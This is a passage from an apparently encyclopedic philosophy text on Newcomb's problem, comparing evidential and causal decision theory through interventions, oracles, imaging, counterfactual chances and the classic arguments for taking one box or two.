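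Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of this dispute is over the use of words such as "belief", "prediction" and "intention", and that Joyce largely agrees with the other side on substance. Both sides can accept that an agent shouldn't treat a forecast of its own choice as a reason for making it. But this restriction is much weaker than the strong thesis, and the arguments for going further depend on a doubtful way of measuring credence.

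### Treating the choice as an intervention

If an agent can have credences about its choice, they may be correlated with its credences about the forecast. In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued that a real choice would have no such correlation. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* reconstructs their argument, which uses causal models, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer influence it. The advertiser who gets everyone to open umbrellas is intervening, so those umbrellas are no evidence of rain.

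The argument relies on the *causal Markov condition*. Roughly, two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they both affect something whose value is already known. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition usually causes both the forecast and the choice. If the agent's decision is an intervention, however, the disposition no longer influences which boxes the agent takes. The decision and the forecast then have no common cause, so the million is equally probable whatever the agent decides.

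An agent can now use EDT's formula, conditioning on the intervention instead of the ordinary act. Because the million is equally probable either way, the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher, as it is under CDT.

Meek and Glymour concluded that one-boxers and two-boxers may agree about what makes a choice rational and disagree only about whether an act is an intervention, and so about what to condition on.

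An obvious difficulty is that the agent has no reason to think it is intervening, since the predictor has been right about nearly everyone else and the agent has no evidence that it is an exception. Stern says a defender of the proposal can accept this. On this view, the agent should be confident that it isn't making a genuine choice. But the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so the agent should ignore the possibility that its choice isn't genuine and choose as though it were intervening.

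The instruction to ignore the likely case makes a large difference to what EDT recommends. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of ordinary acts and does no better than a coin toss with interventions. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's overall accuracy is above 0.5005, so an agent that took both possibilities into account would have to be about 99.9% sure that it was intervening before EDT favoured taking both boxes. Gallow rejects the view of choice behind the proposal, holding that free choices have past causes, which others can use to predict them.

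### The two meteorologists

Stern raises a further objection that applies even if every genuine choice is an intervention. The causal Markov condition is a plausible rule for objective chances, but not for credences. An agent can be certain that two things are causally unconnected and have independent chances, and still be right to treat one as evidence about the other.

In Stern's example, two meteorologists forecast the chances of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai on 31 July. Both treat the two events as independent. The pessimist gives each a chance of 0.8, and the optimist gives each a chance of 0.4. Someone in New Orleans knows that one of them is right but has no idea which, so their credence in bad air in Shanghai is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

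On the day, they look out of the window and see rain. Rain was twice as likely if the pessimist was right, so their credence in the pessimist rises from 1/2 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

Their credence in bad air in Shanghai should now be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is also 2/3. If New Orleans had been dry, the same calculation would have given 0.5. The rain there doesn't affect the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which meteorologist to trust.

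Someone could insist that the two events must have a hidden common cause. Stern replies that the example works equally well with events as remote as rain in New Orleans and a European victory in the next football World Cup. Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu have argued instead that a person in this position may keep both sets of chances in mind without averaging them into a single credence. Stern accepts that this is sometimes reasonable, but not that it is always required. A person who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed can surely have a credence of 0.75 in heads.

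The same numbers are also a problem for Meek and Glymour. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. On one, there is a 0.8 chance that it decides on one box and an independent 0.8 chance that the million is there. On the other, both chances are 0.4. Stern's chances, unlike Lewis's, can be between 0 and 1 for past events, and they also take account of the agent's evidence. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the probability of the million is 2/3 given a decision to take one box and 0.5 given a decision to take both. EDT then values one-boxing at about $666,667 and two-boxing at $501,000. So EDT again recommends one-boxing, even though the decision is an intervention and is independent of the million on each hypothesis.

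### Must the chances be even?

The correlation arises because the choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. It disappears if every hypothesis gives the choice the same chance. Call this chance c, and let aᵢ be the agent's credence in hypothesis i and mᵢ the chance of the million on that hypothesis. Since the choice and the million are independent on each hypothesis,

P(choice and million) = Σ aᵢ × c × mᵢ = c × Σ aᵢmᵢ = P(choice) × P(million).

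If the chance of deciding on one box in the example is instead 0.5 on both hypotheses, and the chances of the million stay at 0.8 and 0.4, the probability of the million becomes 0.6 whatever the agent decides. One-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $601,000.

Stern therefore considers a principle called *Chance Indifference*, which says that a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance, so each of two options must have a chance of 0.5. The idea is that if the chances already inclined an agent towards one option, the choice wouldn't be fully its own. The principle is nearly the opposite of the strong thesis. Levi and Spohn wanted a free agent to have no probabilities for its options, whereas an agent that accepts Chance Indifference and follows the chances has a precise credence in each.

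A weaker principle, *Chance Transparency*, requires the agent to be certain of the chance of each option but doesn't require the chances to be equal. It would also restore independence in ordinary cases. If the agent knows that its chance of deciding on one box is 0.9, it learns nothing new about which hypothesis is true from deciding on one box. Stern connects this principle with the idea that people know what they intend without observing themselves. For Stern's purposes, the principle's weakness is that it doesn't guarantee the advice of CDT when the agent has news of something its choice will cause. Chance Indifference rules such cases out, because the news would make the chances unequal and the choice would no longer be genuine.

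People rarely face a decision with an even chance of taking each option, or know their chances for certain. In the earlier example, the psychologist's subjects had a 0.99 or 0.01 chance of one-boxing, so none of them would be making a genuine choice by the standard of Chance Indifference. Those who didn't know their own disposition would also fail Chance Transparency. A forecaster who relies on causes can't predict more accurately than the chances allow, so Chance Indifference implies that if such forecasters are reliable, most of the agents they predict aren't genuinely choosing.

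The principle also gives the wrong result in easy decisions. Most people offered $100 or $1 have a chance close to 1 of taking the $100, because they can see that it is better, and a computer program written to take the larger sum may have a chance of exactly 1. It would be strange if an agent's choice became less genuine as the agent responded more reliably to its reasons. Someone could instead treat even chances as a fiction that an agent adopts while it deliberates, but the agent would then need a reason to set aside what it knows about itself. That reason couldn't be that its choice is independent of the forecast, since the fiction was supposed to establish that.

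Stern allows that Chance Indifference may be naïve and "probably false on action-theoretic grounds". If it is false, Stern suggests, the result may be a new argument against two-boxing for people who think of choices as interventions. At the least, they would need another way to derive CDT's advice from EDT.

### When an oracle says the agent will take $1

Gallow describes an agent that can have either $1 or $100 for certain. Before it chooses, an oracle with foreknowledge announces that it will take the $1. Gallow says it should take the $100. The announcement changes neither what the agent wants nor what it believes each choice would bring. CDT still values the options at $1 and $100. EDT does too, provided the agent gives a nonzero probability to taking the $100. If that probability is zero, the conditional probabilities EDT needs are undefined under the usual formula.

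The agent might object that it knew it would take the $1, so the outcome was inevitable. Gallow replies that knowing an outcome doesn't make it inevitable. In Gallow's example, someone with an important meeting knows they will stay in bed. They can't excuse themselves by saying they have no reason to get up because they will miss the meeting anyway. They will miss it only because they stay in bed, and if they got up, they wouldn't have known that they would miss it.

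A prediction of one's own failure can still be useful for other purposes. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against completely banning such predictions from deliberation, but holds that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person still apply to some extent to people who fall short of them. The person in bed might sensibly warn their colleagues to expect their absence, but should still get up.

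Whether the agent *could* take the $100 depends partly on how reliable the oracle is. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, whichever sum the agent is going to take, and that before the announcement the agent was 99.9% confident of taking the $100. Its credence that it will take the $1 should now be

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

The agent should think the oracle has probably made one of its rare mistakes. An agent that had been undecided, with a credence of 0.5 in each option, should instead be 99% confident that it will take the $1. But even this agent can deliberate, notice that $100 is better, and form the intention to take it. Gallow says that as the agent watches itself carry out the intention, it should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that the agent has misremembered the announcement.

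On Levi's view, if the agent were absolutely certain of the announcement, taking the $100 would no longer be a serious possibility for it, and so would not be one of its options. Gallow answers that the agent shouldn't take the announcement for granted, since deliberating could give the agent good reason to stop believing it.

Gallow also uses the case against an earlier theory of Stern's, on which an agent should hold its foreknowledge fixed when it considers what would happen if it chose differently. Suppose the oracle announces only that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. The agent must then imagine taking the $1 and still ending up $100 richer, so taking the $1 is permissible on this theory. Stern replies that an agent that is certain its news comes from the choice it is making can also be sure that the choice isn't genuine, so what it does doesn't matter. This reply is hard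 to accept, because taking the $1 would leave the agent $99 worse off than taking the $100.

If the oracle *cannot* be wrong, then by the principle that Salmón discusses, an agent that has heard it predict that the agent will take the $1 has no chance of taking the $100. But the prediction depends on the choice, and such an oracle would never make that prediction to an agent that would take the $100 whatever it heard.

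## When do counterfactual and conditional probabilities differ?

After an oracle has announced that an agent will take the $1, we can still ask what would happen if the agent took the $100. We are then supposing something that may well be false. There are two ways to do this, and they can lead to very different conclusions. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, give the example of President Nixon alone in his office in the 1970s. Suppose that Nixon *had* pressed the nuclear button. The Soviet Union would no doubt have retaliated, with devastating results. Now suppose that Nixon *did* press it. We know there was no nuclear war, so something must have stopped the attack before anyone fired a missile.

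A person who supposes that Nixon did press the button treats this as new evidence and adds it to everything else they know, including that there was no war. The result is a conditional probability. A person who supposes that Nixon had pressed it must set aside some of what they know to work out how events would have unfolded, which gives a counterfactual probability.

Conditional probability has a standard formula. Philosophers have proposed several ways to calculate counterfactual probability, and some of them give different answers when an agent has news from the future.

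### Imaging

*Imaging* is a way of supposing that an agent performs an act. It moves each possible world's probability to the worlds that would result from the act. In Gallow's example, an agent takes one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Yesterday someone predicted which box the agent would take. They put $100 in each box if they predicted Lefty, and $10 in each if they predicted Righty. The agent is certain that the prediction is accurate.

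Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will take Lefty. There are four possible worlds to consider:

| Possible world | Credence now | Conditional on Lefty | Imaged on Lefty | Conditional on Righty | Imaged on Righty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in each box, agent takes Lefty | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 in each box, agent takes Righty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $10 in each box, agent takes Lefty | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
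| $10 in each box, agent takes Righty | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected money | $64 | $100 | $64 | $10 | $64 |

Conditioning on Lefty rules out the worlds where the agent takes Righty and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging on Lefty instead moves the probability of each Righty world to a world where the agent takes Lefty. If the boxes hold $10 each and the agent takes Righty, taking Lefty would also have yielded $10. The 0.4 probability of that Righty world therefore moves to the world where the boxes hold $10 each and the agent takes Lefty, even though the agent is certain that this world isn't the actual one.

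On EDT, Lefty is worth $90 more than Righty, so an agent who follows it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. On CDT, the two are worth the same. Gallow imagines seeing what is in the boxes while a friend pays the $90. Whether both boxes hold $100 or both hold $10, the friend could have had the same amount from Righty without paying.

Each world in this example sends all of its probability to one other world or keeps it. When an act has uncertain results, a world's probability may have to be divided among several others. If w is a possible world and w_A(S) is the probability, in that world, that S would result from act A, the general formula is

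P_A(S) = Σ P(w) × w_A(S).

The formula does not specify where the probability should go. That depends on what would have happened, and versions of CDT differ on this.

### Versions of causal decision theory

Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* compares the founders' versions of causal decision theory. These versions differ mainly in how much they assume is definite about what would happen if the agent acted.

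The simplest version, from Stalnaker and from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), uses the agent's credences in counterfactuals as weights. This works only if there is a definite fact about what would happen.

Gallow shows that the theory otherwise permits an agent to buy a bet that is certain to lose money. Suppose the agent is offered a $100 bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The agent would certainly lose either $99 or $100 by buying it. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if the agent bet, it would lose $99" and "if the agent bet, it would lose $100" are both false. Both therefore have a probability of zero, so the bet's expected value is zero and the theory permits the agent to buy it.

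Lewis avoided this by assuming only that there is a fact about what the *chances* would be. The coin would have a 0.5 chance of landing heads, so the expected loss is $99.50. Brian Skyrms, another founder of CDT, reached much the same theory by having the agent divide its credence among hypotheses about the relevant factors outside its influence. Each hypothesis, together with an act, determines the chances of the outcomes.

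Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce assume even less. Joyce says the facts don't determine a particular chance that a child you never have would have grown up to be a dentist. Sobel and Joyce therefore build their theories on imaging itself, and interpret the resulting probability of each outcome as how likely it would be if the agent acted.

| Version of CDT | What must be definite | Probability of S if the agent did A |
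|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | What would happen | Credence that S would be the case if the agent did A |
| Lewis; Skyrms | What the chances would be | Average of the chances S might have, weighted by credence |
| Sobel; Joyce | Neither | Probability of S after imaging on A |

These differences rarely affect the advice. Gallow proves that the theories of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce assign the same values if the counterfactual chances are definite, imaging follows those chances, and the agent has no inadmissible evidence about the future. An agent who has consulted an oracle may have such evidence.

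"What an act would bring about" can also mean either what the act would cause or what depends on whether it is done. Brian Hedden describes someone who wants a window broken and sees that another person's rock is about to hit it. If the first person throws a rock too, it will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing it takes some effort. The throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not they throw. Hedden used cases like this to argue that a decision theory based on counterfactuals is better than a causal one. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT were already concerned with what an agent's choice influences, and the choice here doesn't influence whether the window breaks.

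### What stays the same when an agent acts differently

Suppose a perfect predictor left the opaque box empty, and the agent took both boxes. Gallow observes that many people can hear a true reading of each of these claims:

- If the agent had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the agent would have got $1,000,000.
- If the agent had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, and the agent would have got nothing.

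To conclude that a different choice would have meant getting the million, a person has to reason from that choice back to what would have led to it, which philosophers call *backtracking*. CDT requires a reading of the counterfactual that changes only the agent's choice and whatever that choice influences.

Elstein and Williams explain the two readings in terms of chances at different times. Their example is Rhodri, a prisoner in a well-guarded tower. If he tried to escape today, the guards would almost certainly catch him. Yesterday evening, however, he could have arranged to drug the guards, and he was much more likely to attempt an escape with this preparation than without it. So yesterday the chance that he would succeed, given that he tried to escape today, was high. That chance is now low, because he made no preparations.

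The chances change in the same way in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the chance of the million is high given one-boxing and low given two-boxing. Once the predictor has acted, the chance is 1 if it filled the box and 0 if it left the box empty, whatever the agent does. CDT would recommend one-boxing to an agent who used the chances from before the forecast.

Backtracking can be good reasoning. Suppose a companion in the same room claims to have heard thunder, and you doubt it because you would have heard it too. Your reasoning backtracks to a flash of lightning whose thunder you both would have heard. Elstein and Williams think that a person testing a hypothesis may need to consider such common causes. They argue that only the differences an act would make are relevant to deciding what to do, so the agent should use the chances just before it acts. One-boxers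 can accept the whole account of chances and dispute this claim about decisions.

### Supposing a different prediction

One can also ask how the agent would have chosen if the prediction had been different. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about agents who take one box and 99% of the time about agents who take two, and an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to do either.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
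|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

If the observer learns that the forecast was "two boxes", their credence that the agent will take one box should fall to

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.495) = 0.01.

Now suppose the observer has learned nothing, and asks how likely the agent *would* be to take one box *had* the forecast been "two boxes". If the forecast does not influence the choice, changing the forecast would leave the choice as it is. Imaging therefore moves the 0.495 in the top left of the table to the top right, adding it to the 0.005 already there. The probability that the agent would take one box is still 0.5.

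If someone broke into the predictor's office and changed the forecast to "two boxes" without telling the agent, the altered forecast would be right only half of the time. The predictor is 99% accurate because its forecasts normally depend on the agent's character, and changing a forecast doesn't change that character. If the observer instead asks what would have led the predictor to forecast two-boxing, they are backtracking. The most likely answer is that the agent had a different character, which would have made one-boxing improbable.

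Tampering with the report of an oracle with foreknowledge would also leave the probability of one-boxing at 0.5, because the report is an effect of the choice. The oracle and the predictor differ only when one supposes a different *choice*, which would very probably have changed the oracle's report but not the predictor's forecast.

### Skyrms's thesis

Skyrms proposed a general link between counterfactuals and chance. According to *Skyrms's thesis*, a rational person's credence that B would have been the case if A had been is their expectation of the conditional chance of B given A:

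P(A > B) = Σ x × P(Ch(B|A) = x).

The relevant chance is usually the chance just before A would have happened. Schultheis illustrates the thesis in *Counterfactual Probability* with a coin that nobody tossed at noon. If you know that the coin was fair, you should be 50% confident that it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. If you instead think its chance of landing heads was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, you should be 45% confident (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6).

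The thesis suggests an exact answer to the question of when counterfactual and conditional probabilities differ. Bradley (2016), in *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, derives it from simpler principles. If you take for granted a hypothesis about the chance of B given A, then your credence in B on the supposition that A should match that chance, whichever way you suppose A. The two ways of supposing can therefore give different results only if they assign different probabilities to the hypotheses. Where h stands for each hypothesis in turn, and ch_h(B|A) is the conditional chance according to it,

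P(B|A) = Σ ch_h(B|A) × P(h|A)

P(A > B) = Σ ch_h(B|A) × P(h).

The two probabilities can differ only if A is evidence about which hypothesis is true. In Newcomb's problem, the chance of the million is 1 on the hypothesis that it is there and 0 on the hypothesis that it isn't. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis and the predictor is 99% accurate, the conditional probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The counterfactual probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

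Counterfactual and conditional probabilities can also differ without a predictor. Bradley describes Jim, an investor who rarely loses money, and a fashionable market in ostrich-farming futures that wise observers think is a bubble. It is reasonable to say both that if Jim invests, he will make a lot of money, and that if he were to invest, he would make a loss. His investing would be evidence that the market is sounder than it looks, but it wouldn't make the market any sounder.

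Bradley's derivation assumes that supposing an act leaves the probabilities of the chance hypotheses unchanged, which Bradley doubts is always true. The assumption might fail, for instance, if taking up smoking were correlated with genes that affect a person's chance of getting cancer from it. But Bradley also says that someone who supposes an intervention shouldn't revise their beliefs about its usual causes. If the intervention itself is uncorrelated with the genes, the smoking case is not an exception.

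Schultheis raises a more serious problem. Suppose you know that the untossed coin was fair, so your credence that it would have landed heads is 0.5. If you then learned that it would have landed heads, your credence in the counterfactual would be 1, and by Skyrms's thesis you would have to be certain that the chance of heads had been 1, because an average of chances can't otherwise be 1. If you learned that the counterfactual was false, you would have to be certain that the chance had been 0. But your present credences must be an average of the credences you would have in these two cases. You would therefore already have to be 50% confident that the chance was 1 and 50% confident that it was 0, even though you know it was 0.5.

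Schultheis keeps the idea behind the thesis by making it sensitive to context. When people consider what would have happened, they hold some of their knowledge fixed, such as what happened before Oswald shot Kennedy, and set aside the rest. On this view, your credence in the counterfactual should equal the chance of B given A *together with what you hold fixed*. What you hold fixed also affects which proposition the counterfactual sentence expresses. When you learn something new, the same words may express a different proposition, and the argument no longer works.

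### The Chance Equation

Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne give counterfactuals chances of their own. Dorr (2024), in *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals*, a talk based on their joint work, defends the *Chance Equation*:

Ch(A > B) = Ch(B|A), with both chances at the same time.

If a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads given that someone tosses it, there is also a 0.5 chance that "if someone tossed the coin, it would land heads" is true. This fits Stalnaker's view, which Lewis rejected, that an untossed coin either would have landed heads or would not. Dorr restricts this equality to cases where the antecedent is roughly the kind of thing an ordinary sentence without an "if" can express, because Stalnaker proved that an unrestricted version has absurd consequences. The counterfactual must also hold fixed only the laws of nature and history up to the time in question. Even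 then, the two chances are only approximately equal in Dorr's final version.

Many counterfactuals hold more fixed than that. In Dorr's example, Jones is at the top of a burning building and in ten minutes will have to either jump or risk the stairs. He is very unlikely to jump unless there is a net. A fire engine is bringing one but is stuck in traffic.

To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the net arrives in time. Jones has a 0.95 chance of jumping if it does and a 0.01 chance if it doesn't. A jump has a 0.9 chance of being survivable with the net and a 0.05 chance without it. The chance that Jones jumps with a net below is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the chance that he jumps without one is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. His chance of surviving *given that he jumps* is therefore

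(0.095 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.05) / (0.095 + 0.009) ≈ 0.83.

But it sounds right to say that Jones probably wouldn't survive if he were to jump, since the net probably won't be there and jumping wouldn't bring it. For counterfactuals that hold a later fact fixed, Dorr averages over the ways that fact may turn out, using their present chances:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

A jump is good evidence that there is a net, just as one-boxing is good evidence that the million is in the box. But in this case the counterfactual and conditional probabilities use objective chances in two different ways, and they would still differ even if Jones knew all the chances.

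### Morgenbesser's coin

An example credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows how much people hold fixed when they judge counterfactuals. You refuse to bet on heads, and then someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. It now seems certain that you would have won if you had bet, yet when you had to decide, your chance of winning given that you bet was 0.5.

Following several other philosophers, Gallow concludes that when people suppose an act, they hold fixed whatever is causally independent of it. Your bet wouldn't have affected the toss, so the coin would still have landed heads. The example is a problem for the simple form of Skyrms's thesis, which equates your credence with the earlier chance of 0.5. Schultheis's version can give the right answer because it lets the speaker hold fixed how the coin landed.

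The example does not refute Dorr and Hawthorne either. Before the toss, the coin had a 0.5 chance of landing heads, in which case you would have won if you had bet, and a 0.5 chance of landing tails, in which case you would have lost. So the chance that you would win if you bet was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Your *credence* is higher later because you have seen the result.

Elstein and Williams describe a fair coin spinning in the air, which a trusted oracle has said will land heads. Going by the chances, you should be 50% confident that you would win if you bet on heads, but if you trust the oracle, you should apparently be close to 100% confident. Elstein and Williams hesitate to make an exception for inadmissible evidence such as the oracle's prediction, because people also suppose things to test hypotheses. For example, to argue that a certain cause would have been unlikely to produce an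 explosion, a person has to set aside their knowledge that the explosion happened. They leave the puzzle open.

### Betting on heads when the coin will land tails

Gallow's solution uses a similar case. Someone is about to toss a fair coin. For $50, the agent can buy a bet that pays $150 if the coin lands heads, so the agent would gain $100 or lose $50. Before the agent decides, an oracle announces that the coin will land tails, and the agent is certain that this is true. The agent's decision does not affect the toss. Refusing the bet is worth $0, and the agent should obviously refuse.

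Gallow thinks the chance of heads is still 0.5. CDT's recommendation then depends on how the theory measures what would happen if the agent bet.

If the probability of winning is just the conditional chance of heads given that the agent bets, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25. The announcement does not change this value, so under CDT the agent should buy a bet it knows it will lose.

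**Strong Centering.** According to this principle, if the agent actually does A, then what would happen if it did A is whatever actually happens. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals implies something similar, but Lewis didn't build the principle into CDT. Others have done so; Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, discusses a version of CDT that replaces ordinary chances with "centered" ones. Let b be the agent's credence that it will bet. If it does bet, the coin will land tails, and the bet costs it $50. If it doesn't bet, the principle does not apply, and the chances still give betting a value of $25. The expected value of betting is therefore

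−50b + 25(1 − b) = 25 − 75b.

An agent with a credence of 0.9 that it will bet values the bet at −$42.50 and should refuse. As it becomes more confident that it will refuse, the value it assigns to the bet rises. Once b is below 1/3, CDT again recommends betting, although the agent has known all along that the coin will land tails.

Gallow adds a principle, Causal Independence, that anything causally independent of the choice would be the same whichever option the agent took. The coin will land tails, so it would still land tails if the agent bet, and the bet is worth −$50 regardless of what the agent expects to do.

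| Assumption | Value of betting | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional chance | $25 | Bet |
| Strong Centering alone | $25 − $75 × credence in betting | Depends on what the agent expects to do |
| Causal Independence | −$50 | Refuse |

The bet is also worth −$50 under EDT, because the agent is certain of tails whether or not it bets. If the oracle were right only 99% of the time, the bet would be worth 0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × (−$50) = −$48.50 under both EDT and CDT with Causal Independence. So here the counterfactual probability of winning equals the agent's conditional credence. If Gallow is right about the coin, the objective chance differs from both.

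Spencer agrees that the agent should refuse, but for a different reason. Gallow reports that Spencer accepts plain conditional chance as the measure of what would happen and denies that the chance of heads is still 0.5. If foreknowledge of tails reduces that chance to zero, the bet is worth −$50 and Spencer needs no new principle. This solution leaves Lewis's version of CDT intact, but it works only if foreknowledge changes the chance. Gallow's solution works either way, and Morgenbesser's coin supports it without appealing to oracles.

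Lewis and others want to explain causal dependence in terms of counterfactuals. If they accepted Causal Independence, their explanation would be circular, because the principle uses causal independence to decide which counterfactuals are true. The principle also doesn't cover cases where the agent's choice affects the toss, for example by determining which of two coins someone will throw.

### The two probabilities after the agent has acted

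Gibbard and Harper proved a result that seems to undermine the distinction. *Conditional on the agent's doing A*, the probability that S would hold if the agent did A equals the conditional probability of S given A.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out the proof. If the agent does A, then "if the agent did A, S would be the case" is true exactly when S is true. This assumption is a form of Strong Centering. It follows that "A, and if A then S would be the case" is equivalent to "A and S", so

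P(A > S | A) = P((A > S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S|A).

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has equal credence in taking one box and taking both. The counterfactual probability that the million would be there if the agent took one box is 0.5. The conditional probability that the million is there is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that the agent takes both. The counterfactual probability is the average of these two conditional probabilities.

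This doesn't mean that CDT and EDT give the same advice. CDT compares the options using one set of credences about the contents of the box. An agent that learns it is going to take one box becomes more confident that the million is there, but that makes both options look better:

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Given that the agent takes one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
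| Given that the agent takes both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 in each row. EDT compares the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row. The proof shows that CDT also assigns EDT's figures, each from the point of view of an agent that has already learned what it will do. Whether an agent should compare figures from two different points of view is still disputed.

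The result does raise a problem for a proposed compromise. Andy Egan describes Mary, who is considering whether to shoot a dictator and wants to do so only if she would hit him. She may have a brain lesion that causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She now thinks she probably won't shoot and would probably hit him if she did. But shooting would be strong evidence that she has the lesion and will miss. Egan thinks that Mary shouldn't shoot, and that she should judge each act by the causal beliefs she would have after learning that she had done it.

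Gibbard and Harper's result implies that this rule always agrees with EDT, so the rule also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where Egan accepts CDT's advice to take both boxes. Egan therefore can't use the rule to combine his reason for not shooting with two-boxing, but this leaves open whether CDT is right about Mary.

Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's version, which uses counterfactuals about chances. Once the agent conditions on an act, its credences in these counterfactuals become its credences about the actual chances given that act. The resulting probability of S matches the agent's conditional credence only if that credence follows its beliefs about chance. In Gallow's coin case it doesn't, because the agent is certain of tails but thinks the chance of tails is 0.5.

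Fusco favours a different answer to Egan, in which causal decision theorists question how people learn counterfactuals. Someone who has ruled out rain and then accepts that it *might* rain has to raise their credence in rain above zero, which conditioning cannot do. If accepting a counterfactual about chances changes credences in a similar way, the credence Mary would have after shooting may differ from the one she gets now by conditioning on the shot.

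## What should an agent do when its choice has been predicted?

An agent who accepts that the conditional and counterfactual probabilities of getting the million differ must still decide which to act on. Each side in Newcomb's problem has an argument that seems decisive on its own.

### The friend behind the opaque box

The dominance argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the predictor forecast. Nozick added a friend who can see into the opaque box through its open back but isn't allowed to speak. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, the friend hopes the agent will take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that the agent knows what the friend would advise without hearing it, and asks why the agent shouldn't follow that advice.

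A follower of EDT can answer that the friend has seen the contents and the agent hasn't, so the agent's act is still evidence about them for the agent but not for the friend. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied in this way to John Pollock. Pollock imagined a genetic test that would tell the agent what the predictor had done, and argued that an agent who would take both boxes after either result should take both without the test. According to Ahmed, the agent faces a different problem after the test, because the act is no longer a symptom of what is in the box.

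The reply has an awkward consequence if the test costs $500 and the agent learns of it only after the predictor has filled the box. Suppose that the people who would pay are mostly those disposed to take one box, so that paying is as good a sign of the million as one-boxing is. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT values paying for the test and then taking both boxes at

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 − $500 = $990,500.

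This is $500 more than the value of taking one box. But the agent will take both boxes whatever the test shows, and could do so now without paying. Neal discusses a parallel case about smoking and finds it clearly irrational to pay. A defender of EDT has to say paying is worthwhile because of what it indicates, even though the agent has no use for the information.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers point to the results. Suppose 1,000 people play, half take each option, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

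| | Took one box | Took both |
|---|---|---|
| Million in the opaque box | 495 people, $1,000,000 each | 5 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 5 people, $0 each | 495 people, $1,000 each |
| Average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A one-boxer may ask why two-boxers aren't rich if their choice is rational. An agent about to take both boxes can't reply that it expects to be one of the lucky five, because it has no reason to think itself an exception.

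Two-boxers reply that the averages compare people whose boxes had different contents. In each row of the table, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more. The one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave most of them a full box, and they would have been slightly richer if they had taken both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so it is no surprise that irrational people do well in it.

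One-boxers can accept everything in this reply and still object that the agent doesn't know whether the box is empty. The agent's choice is the best evidence it will have until the box is opened, and one-boxers see no reason to ignore it. Two-boxers also take this evidence into account, and so expect to find the box empty, but they deny that it is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

Defenders of CDT can also concede that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box. They can still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The two judgements are consistent because the first is about an act before the forecast and the second is about an act after it.

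Some people think a perfect predictor would settle the matter in favour of taking one box, since the agent could then get only $1,000,000 or $1,000. Jordan Howard Sobel disagreed, because even an agent who is certain to find the million after taking one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it recommends one-boxing to an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires. Their argument is easiest to follow in a medical case where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan enjoys smoking and badly wants to avoid cancer. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't protect her. But smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to advise her to abstain.

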